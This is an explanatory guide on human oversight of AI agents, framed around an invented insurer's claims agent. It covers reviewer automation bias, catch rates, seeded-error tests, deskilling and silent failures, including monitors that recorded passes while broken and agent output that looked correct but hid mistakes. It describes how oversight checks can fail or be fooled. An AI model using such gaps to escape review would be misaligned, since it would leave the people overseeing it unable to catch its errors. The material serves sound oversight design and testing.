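| Agent's error rate | Errors in 1,000 claims | Errors reviewers catch | Errors they miss |
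|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Policyholders are better off with the improved agent because fewer errors reach them, even though reviewers miss a larger share of the agent's errors. But reviewers now correct only 7 claims in 1,000, and they would cancel out that benefit if they wrongly overrode about as many correct decisions. An insurer should therefore recalculate whether its approval gate is worthwhile each time the agent gets noticeably better.

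### Anchoring on the AI's figure

Anchoring happens when a judgment stays too close to a figure the person has already seen. Researchers often measure the pull of somebody else's figure with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer would value a ruined carpet at £900 and the agent proposes £600. If the reviewer settles on £750, the weight is (750 − 900) ÷ (600 − 900) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the agent, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure.

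In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew when they had to hurry.

A weight near one half isn't necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues point out that moving halfway towards good, independent advice is usually rational, and the AI made the experts more accurate overall. But about 7% of the time, an expert abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one from the AI. Anchoring does harm because it pulls experts towards the AI's advice whether that advice is right or wrong.

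One precaution is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has formed an opinion. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) gives some support for this. In the study, 312 people saw a number either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. When people saw the number first, their estimates were, on average, 51% of the way from that number to the true value. The average was 68% for people who saw it afterwards, so the number influenced them less.

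Evidence from breast scans is less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 examinations and researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When the altered suggestion came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When it came after their own reading, they gave up a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 (34%). The two percentages measure slightly different mistakes, but hiding the suggestion at first clearly didn't stop it from influencing the radiologists once they saw it.

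Both figures fell by about half when the radiologists saw heatmaps showing which part of the scan the AI had relied on. However, they used the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The experiment also had too few readers and too many wrong suggestions to estimate how often this happens in a clinic.

Asking for the reviewer's own answer first still has a practical advantage, because the organisation can record that answer. If the reviewer wrote £900 and then approved £600, someone can ask what changed their mind. If they saw the £600 figure first, nobody can tell whether they ever had a different opinion.

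### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewers who make these mistakes may still improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines this possibility using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

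People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on who was better at the task:

- When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.
- When people were better alone, the combination did better than either, by 0.46. In the same researchers' experiment on identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

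Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. They found losses when people chose between fixed options. They found a small gain in tasks that involved creating something, but it could have been due to chance.

In over 95% of the human-AI combinations studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as at an approval gate. An insurer whose agent is more accurate than its reviewers should therefore expect the reviewers to make the average result worse. It may still want them to check claims where an error would do exceptional harm, since the average can be good even when a few such errors occur.

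These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked samples of the agents' work. By October the analysis covered 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone.

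Newer AI has evidently not solved the problem. The earlier finding that AI helped people who outperformed it also looks weaker now, because adding generative AI no longer improved their results by a wide margin in the experiments. Combinations did better when the people and the AI handled separate parts of the work, although this was only a correlation. Many of the experiments probably used models that much stronger ones have since replaced.

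### Overseeing current agents

An agent's work often looks finished, which gives a reviewer little reason to suspect it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well 36 people with at least basic programming skills could oversee a coding agent. Each person had six short tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed every check but contained a hidden mistake. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

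The reviewers fixed 28 of 71 hidden mistakes (39%), although they readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers who overlook an error may feel as confident as those who find it, so an insurer can't rely on its reviewers to report that they are unsure.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily change in a larger study, but it suggests that complacency can return quickly.

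Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so slower checking alone may not explain the difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The insurer should probably choose reviewers who know about burst pipes over those who know about AI.

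Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers compared an ordinary record of the agent's steps with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the evidence.

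People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary record and 37 of 48 with the new display. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The researchers suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this higher confidence, because a tick appeared whenever the agent wrongly classed a requirement as met. The study is too small to rule out a gain in accuracy, but the insurer shouldn't assume that a tidy checklist will help its reviewers, especially if the agent fills it in.

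AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer a question or decline. They declined far less often when AI advice was available, even when a wrong answer cost them 10 cents and declining cost nothing. In claims review, "I can't tell from these photographs" is often the right answer, but a reviewer who sees a confident recommendation from the agent may be less likely to give it.

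In laboratory work with several AI agents, the agents may catch more errors than people do. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which the human team member detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The lead agent caught between 41% and 48% of all the errors, including many of its own. These figures exclude errors that nobody found, so the human's true catch rate was probably lower.

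Not every study finds people deferring to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that a second reader was more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from AI than from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Even so, overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a human), because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy scans as suspicious.

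*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who didn't. This is some evidence that professionals don't simply copy an AI's assessment. But the comparison wasn't designed to show what they would do when the assessment is wrong, which is what an organisation needs to know about its reviewers.

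### The shortcuts developers take

Experiments show how people handle tasks set by researchers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on ordinary work, based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 software developers, nearly all of whom used coding agents several times a week.

The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They set limits and wrote standing instructions, then planned the work with the agent and broke it into small pieces. They rarely watched it while it ran, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the code, and how thoroughly they did so depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on knowing how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

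Reviewing everything was tiring, partly because each correction could change other parts of the code and force the developer to start again. They coped with several shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. At the insurer, a reviewer might read "compare the bill with the price list" in the agent's plan and assume that it had done so.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. The insurer's nearest equivalent is a message from the payment system that an order was valid, which doesn't show that the amount was right.
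- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanation or a summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer had used an unfamiliar programming language and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gained confidence when two different agents agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more work than anyone can fully check. That is fair, and on a low-stakes prototype a shortcut may be the best use of a developer's time. But *Looks Fine to Me* shows that relying on passed tests is dangerous, since every hidden mistake in its experiment had passed them. Trusting an agent more in an unfamiliar subject is worse, because the reviewer is least able to notice mistakes there.

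Nobody checked the code, so the interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed or whether any shortcut caused harm. We also can't tell from the interviews how common each shortcut is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous resources and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, for which reading every line and relying on a quick glance may both be less practical.

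### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that a law requiring people to catch an AI's mistakes may cause harm if they can't do so reliably. Such rules typically let a public body use an algorithm in sensitive decisions as long as a person can review or override it. Green argues that research gives little reason to believe people can perform this role.

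The rule then makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. Officials and suppliers can point to the human reviewer when critics object, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. The public might have been better protected without the rule, because somebody would have had to defend the algorithm itself.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency would have to submit both the justification and the evidence for public review and approval.

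The newer experiments support much of this. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden mistakes. So awareness of automation bias, which the EU's AI Act calls for, is unlikely to be enough to overcome it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, but concludes that they should supervise agents more closely while the agents work. This could help where an action is slow and somebody has time to watch. But the developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents, and the invented insurer's agent settles 1,600 small claims a day. A rule requiring closer supervision could therefore fail for the reason Green gives.

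Unreliable review can still be worth having. Suppose the insurer's reviewers caught only 39% of errors, as in the coding experiment, and wrongly overrode 0.2% of correct decisions. If the agent is wrong in 5% of the claims they see and each review costs £4, review pays for itself when an error does more than about £227 of harm. If the agent is wrong in only 1%, the figure rises to about £2,083. The evidence against reviewers is therefore a reason to measure and target their work, and it justifies removing them only where review costs more than it saves. Green's own proposal would allow human oversight that an agency can show to be effective.

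### When review does help

Review is most likely to help when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. At the insurer, the reviewer might be able to telephone the plumber, or might remember that a street flooded last winter. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can judge whether it sounds plausible, but wrong summaries often sound plausible too. The insurer should therefore show the reviewer the original bill and policy, and let the reviewer record a figure before seeing the agent's.

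Reviewers also need enough time and few competing tasks. Parasuraman and his colleagues found that people monitored well when monitoring was their only task, and the pathology experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried. The number of approvals also matters. Anthropic found that testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

Reviewers who are sent the kinds of claim the agent most often gets wrong will also see errors more often, so they may get better at spotting them. Automatic checks can reveal some hidden errors. For example, the payment system could compare the date of the damage with the policy's dates and show the reviewer any mismatch. Reviewers still need to examine some unmarked claims from scratch, because the mammography readers did worst where the AI had marked nothing.

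Finally, the insurer can divide the work between the agent and the reviewer instead of having the reviewer repeat what the agent did. The agent could compare the bill with the price list, which it probably does more accurately than a tired reviewer, while the reviewer decides whether the photographs show a burst pipe or years of damp. The newer meta-analysis gives some support for this division, but the insurer would have to test it on its own claims. If reviewers still catch too little to justify their cost, the insurer should lower the agent's limit or improve the automatic checks before hiring more reviewers.

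## Training reviewers and testing whether they catch errors

Watching reviewers work doesn't show a manager how many errors they miss. A training programme should start with the task, then cover how this AI fails, and give trainees real past failures to find. Trainees also need to practise stopping the AI and passing problems on. After that, the organisation has to keep testing them, because the AI, the work and the reviewers all change. The evidence is strongest for exposing trainees to failures and for testing reviewers with known mistakes.

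### Learning the task and the system's faults

Reviewers should be able to do the job without the AI. A new reviewer at the invented insurer might settle 100 old claims from the photographs, bills and policies alone, then compare the results with an experienced handler's. *Looks Fine to Me* gives some support for this. In its coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of hidden mistakes that beginners did. But the programmers already differed in skill when they started, so the experiment doesn't show what a course would achieve.

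Beginners do better with AI's help, but that doesn't show they are learning to work without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five trials in which doctors examined the bowel with a camera. AI helped them find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the paper, the priority question for research is how well they later perform without AI. An insurer that trained new staff alongside AI wouldn't know from their assisted work whether they could estimate the cost of a burst pipe by themselves.

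Next, reviewers need to know the system's usual faults. At the insurer, these might include opening last year's policy and misreading handwritten bills. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose teaching reviewers to distinguish fluent output from correct output and to check the AI's claims against outside evidence. But telling people that a system can fail may do little to change how they use it.

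### Letting trainees meet failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students managed a simulated spacecraft's air supply. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers gave this half feedback on what they had detected.

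In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had met such failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. Most of the first group apparently learned to catch such failures by experiencing one, not from the warning.

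However, the benefit was narrow. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, at almost the same rate in each group. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which trainees met wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't look any harder for faults while the aid was silent. The insurer's trainees should therefore practise on both kinds of failure. Someone who has seen only overpriced repairs may not think to look for a lapsed policy that the agent never mentioned.

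It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) gave 88 students a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. When the aid was wrong at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Most of the difference came from students who saw only five correct diagnoses before the final one. Among those who saw 20, 2 of the 22 who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 22 who had not. These groups are too small to show that the benefit fades, but the insurer would be wise to repeat the exercise.

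Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of them seem to have looked at the information without properly taking it in. A reviewer could likewise open a policy and overlook its dates. The insurer would learn more by asking the reviewer to type in the expiry date than by recording that the file was open.

The participants were students in a simulator, and many still made mistakes after the training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the experiments if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

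For its own training, the insurer could collect 40 of the agent's past failures and mix them with several times as many correct decisions. Trainees would see the right answer after each claim. The correct decisions matter because people who practise only on mistakes may learn to object to everything.

### Practising how to stop and escalate

A reviewer who notices a fault still has to decide what to do. At the insurer, the reviewer can change the claim, return it as undecidable, report a repeated fault to the owner or pause the agent. New reviewers should practise all four, including telling a busy manager that they can't judge a claim from the photographs.

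The independent checker could run a drill every three months on a copy of the live system. In one drill, the agent might start paying a single plumber £500 forty times an hour, a total of £20,000. The reviewer has to pause the copy, reach the owner or a deputy, and write down what happened. Pausing the agent within 3 minutes limits the loss to £1,000. If the reviewer takes 15 minutes to find the right screen, the loss is £5,000.

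Some drills should be false alarms, such as one roofer getting a lot of honest work after a storm. These give reviewers practice at asking before they act, and show whether the insurer really avoids penalising people who pause the system when nothing is wrong. The argument for these drills is practical rather than experimental, because the spacecraft experiments tested whether students noticed faults and rejected bad advice, which is easier than halting a system that an employer depends on.

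### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Suppose the insurer's reviewers approve 97% of the claims they see, the same share that Anthropic reported for permission requests in Claude Code. If reviewers change every error they notice, the approval rate is

1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*

As in the gate formula, *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the catch rate and *f* is the false override rate. Very different reviewers can produce the same answer:

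| AI's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Approval rate | Errors missed in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 97% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% | 70 |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 29 |

The reviewer in the last row reads nothing and rejects 3% of claims at random. If a monthly report gave only the approval rate, its readers couldn't tell this reviewer from the perfect one in the first row.

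Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for other signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. The signs are easy to collect but ambiguous, because practice also makes people faster. Reviewers who know that managers watch their speed can also leave a file open to make a review look longer. To measure the catch rate, the insurer needs claims for which somebody already knows the right answer.

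### How airports test their screeners

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in the review queue to measure or train reviewers. Many airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The software typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags. Security officers press a button when they suspect something and learn at once whether the threat was a projection. If it was, they examine the bag again without the projected image.

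*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who found more of the projected threats also did better in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Earlier research found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

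The newer result is good evidence that projected threats can measure a real skill. It doesn't show that projection makes officers better at finding threats, though airports also use it for that purpose. The idea is that threats are easier to overlook when they are rare, so officers who see them more often should miss fewer.

### Running seeded errors safely

To make seeded errors realistic, the insurer's independent checker could take mistakes that audits have found, change the names, addresses and amounts, and put them into otherwise ordinary files. The set should cover the agent's main kinds of failure, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. It should also include difficult cases, because if everyone passes the test, the insurer can't tell who needs help.

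Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded errors and how the insurer will use the results. The airport's officers knew that projection monitored their performance. But only the checker, and perhaps one engineer, should know which claims are seeded. The claims manager shouldn't know, because a poor result could reflect badly on the manager's department.

The greatest practical danger is that a seeded error reaches a customer. The insurer can reduce this risk by using invented policyholders whose policy numbers the payment and letter systems always reject. An engineer should test this block before the first seed goes in. The plumber on the bill must also be invented, with a telephone number that the checker answers, in case a careful reviewer rings to ask about the price. Each evening, a program can compare the seeds that entered the queue with those that left it, and remove all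 seeds from the actuaries' figures.

Another method is to alter a real claim, as airports do with real bags. This can look more convincing, but a family is waiting for the money, so the system would have to intercept the reviewer's decision, restore the original file and send it straight back for a proper review. An invented claim is safer for most organisations.

Whichever method it uses, the insurer should tell reviewers the answer as soon as they have decided. If a reviewer reports a seed to the owner or pauses the agent because of it, the checker should step in quickly and count the report or pause as a success.

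### How many seeds to use

Suppose the insurer plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 30, a catch rate of 60%. With so few seeds, chance could easily have moved the result. Wilson's formula gives a range for the true rate:

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *q* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, meaning that intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. For 30 seeds caught out of 50, the interval is (0.638 ± 0.141) ÷ 1.077, or about 46% to 72%.

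| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

The earlier example assumed an agent that is wrong in 1% of cases, a false override rate of 0.2% and a cost of £4 per review. On those figures, review with a 46% catch rate pays for itself only if an error costs more than £1,527. With a 72% catch rate, the threshold is £766. If a typical error costs £2,000, the insurer can keep the approval gate without further testing, but if it costs £1,000, a test with 50 seeded errors is too small to decide.

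The insurer's reviewers handle 60 claims a day. Two seeds a day would be about 3% of their work, close to the 2.9% that the airport aimed for. The seeds would take 12 minutes and cost £8 a day, and the insurer would have its 50 results after five weeks. Reviewers would also see about 13 errors a week, including the agent's own, up from three. If this makes them more alert, the measured catch rate will apply only while the seeding continues.

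Judging individual reviewers takes far more seeds. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that officers missed more than one in ten. At that level, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers, and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job, and ideally more than 0.9.

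Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 projections, and 0.9 about 390, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with test length. If the insurer has three reviewers sharing two seeds a day, 170 each would take about a year. The insurer should therefore use the results to assess the team and plan its training, not to decide pay.

Seeded errors don't measure false overrides. To measure those, the insurer could add claims that the agent is known to have settled correctly, but it would need a great many. Even if reviewers left 50 out of 50 such claims unchanged, the real rate of false overrides could still be as high as about 6%, ten times the rate at which the gate stops being useful in the earlier example. It is easier to have a senior handler recheck every override, since there would be only two or three a week at the rates used here.

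### When reviewers learn to recognise the seeds

Reviewers can sometimes spot a seeded error because it looks artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 projected threats to 83 officers. About one in six had earlier been rated as artificial-looking, though Buser and colleagues, describing the same ratings, put the share nearer a third. For example, a bomb might lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe.

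Projected threats at an odd angle were easier to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without them, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%, so the odd angles made officers look only slightly better than they were. Artificial-looking images were much more common among loose items in a tray (45%) than in bags (7%), so a full, slightly untidy file may be the best place to hide a seeded claim.

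Seeds that an insurer makes itself could be much easier to recognise. If every invented plumber has the same style of invoice, reviewers will soon notice. Suppose they catch half of ordinary errors and recognise one seed in six. The measured catch rate will be 1/6 + (5/6 × 50%), or about 58%. If they recognise half of the seeds, the measured rate will be 75%, although they are no better at finding the agent's real mistakes.

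Two warning signs are that reviewers catch old seeds much more often than new ones, and that their catch rate rises while audits still find as many missed errors as before. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but each of its two libraries held about 1,000. An insurer with 100 seeds should retire each one as soon as every reviewer has seen it.

The insurer can also copy the airports' covert tests. A few times a year, the checker could submit an invented claim, with photographs and a bill, through the ordinary website. Any payment would go to an account the insurer owns. This tests the whole process, including whether the agent sends the claim to a human reviewer at all.

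### Whether reviewers lose their own skill

People who rely on an AI may get worse at the task they are supposed to check. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

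Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still lower than the rate before it was introduced.

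A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from that of everything else that also changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests the heavier workload might explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

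The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in other ways. The study also has no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as would be expected if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. Results from similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to settle these questions.

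A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they ended up no better or worse than they began.

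Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. But the Norwegian study also compared different periods without a control group, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Over such a long study, their growing experience could have hidden a small loss.

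Even a temporary loss would matter to the insurer, because its reviewers never stop working with the agent. Every three months, it could ask each reviewer to settle 20 old claims without the agent's suggestions and compare the results with that reviewer's score from initial training. At 15 minutes a claim, each round would take three reviewers 15 hours in total and cost £600.

### Rotation, pauses and work without AI

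Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and they recommend many remedies. Their position paper doesn't test these remedies, but other research is relevant to several of them.

Seeded errors, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call canaries, have the best support as a measurement because of the airport data. They would also use a missed canary to trigger a break, a change of task or more training. That seems reasonable after a run of misses but would be excessive after one, because a reviewer who catches 60% of canaries still misses two in every five.

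They propose rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. This draws on a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people did an automated monitoring task manually for ten minutes and afterwards noticed more of the automation's failures. Officers at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes, but the study didn't test whether this helped.

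Regular work without AI is meant to preserve skill, but the doctors in the Polish study did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas. If AI caused the fall, alternating wasn't enough to prevent it. Those doctors had no immediate way to learn what they had missed, so the insurer's reviewers might gain more from assessing claims without AI if they then get feedback.

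Some indirect evidence supports enforced breaks. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* examined 1,700 procedures in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Repeated alerts may have tired the doctors, although the study didn't test whether a break would have restored the benefit.

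Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also want deliberate pauses before important decisions. The software might ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, or ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the AI's. Experiments on the second idea have had mixed results, as the breast scan study showed. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder, and reviewers who see the same question 60 times a day will soon answer it without thinking. The insurer should probably save such questions for the largest claims.

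An organisation can use its seeded errors to test these remedies, for example by requiring breaks in alternate weeks and comparing catch rates. However, it would need about 350 seeded errors under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, which would take the insurer about 16 months at two a day. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90% would need only about 30 under each, or six weeks in total, so a small team should test the changes it thinks will make a large difference.

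## How failures stay hidden for months or years

A silent failure is one that sets off no alarm, so it can easily become a delayed failure. Testing reviewers doesn't prevent this, because many failures happen in cases that no reviewer sees. There may be no alarm for the fault, or the alarm may have stopped working. The AI's output may look right, or an average may hide the errors. Evidence can also arrive long after the decision, and if it is a complaint, the organisation may refuse to believe it.

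### Faults that no alarm covers

Most alarms show whether a system is running, which is a poor guide to whether its work is right. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a fault they found while testing a gateway, the software that passes an application's requests to several companies' language models. When two requests from the same conversation arrived together, the process handling each one read the conversation so far, added its own turn and saved the result. The second save overwrote the first, so part of the conversation was lost.

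The model then answered from an incomplete history, but the gateway reported success every time, and its error rates and response times looked normal. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be measuring how consistent the model stayed over long conversations. Their catalogue has only five faults, and they both work for a software vendor, so it can't show how common such faults are. But the invented insurer's agent could easily have this fault. If a policyholder sent two photographs at the same moment and the agent kept only the second, it would settle the claim on half the evidence, and the payment would go through normally.

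*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides the fullest record of silent failures in a working agent system. Wu runs a personal assistant, in continuous use since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect information, keep notes and send messages to the user, using models from eight providers. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its settings and behaviour.

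Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. They stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer or app behaved in an unexpected way | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A messaging app folded up long messages, which changed what the user saw |
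| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| The error message got lost or lost its meaning | 5 | A digest failed two days running, with an alert that left out the cause, a used-up free quota |
| A model turned bad input into confident false text | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
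| Nobody carried out a step, or a diagnostic tool was blocked | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu later reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. They could not have fully caught any, and could have given partial warning of only two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought of checking the thing that failed. The checks Wu added afterwards would largely prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again. An organisation's checks therefore mostly cover failures it has already had. If the invented insurer compared the agent's live spending limit with its map every night, it would catch the next forgotten storm limit but not a wrong price for tiles.

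The failures that went unnoticed longest tended to occur where two simple parts interacted and no test covered the combination, rather than in the most complicated code. In one incident, an agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated the file as an ordinary place for notes, but the surrounding software used it to control the agent's replies. Although each part worked as its designers intended, for the next 13 hours the agent answered every message with a short code, which the software removed before sending, so the user received nothing.

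### Alarms that have stopped working

A broken check can be worse than none, because people believe they are protected. The program that ran Wu's checks looked for each check's instructions in a particular field of a file, but 67 checks had them in a field with a different name. For each of those, the program ran an empty instruction, which can't fail, and recorded a pass. This went unnoticed for months, until Wu deliberately introduced a fault that a new check should have caught and saw the check pass.

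Other alarms failed in more ordinary ways. One summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it reported no problems. A monitoring program stopped and stayed off for seven days because nothing checked whether it was running. During a nine-hour outage, three separate alarms failed: a filter for quiet hours blocked even emergency messages, a second program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart program reported success without checking that the system had restarted.

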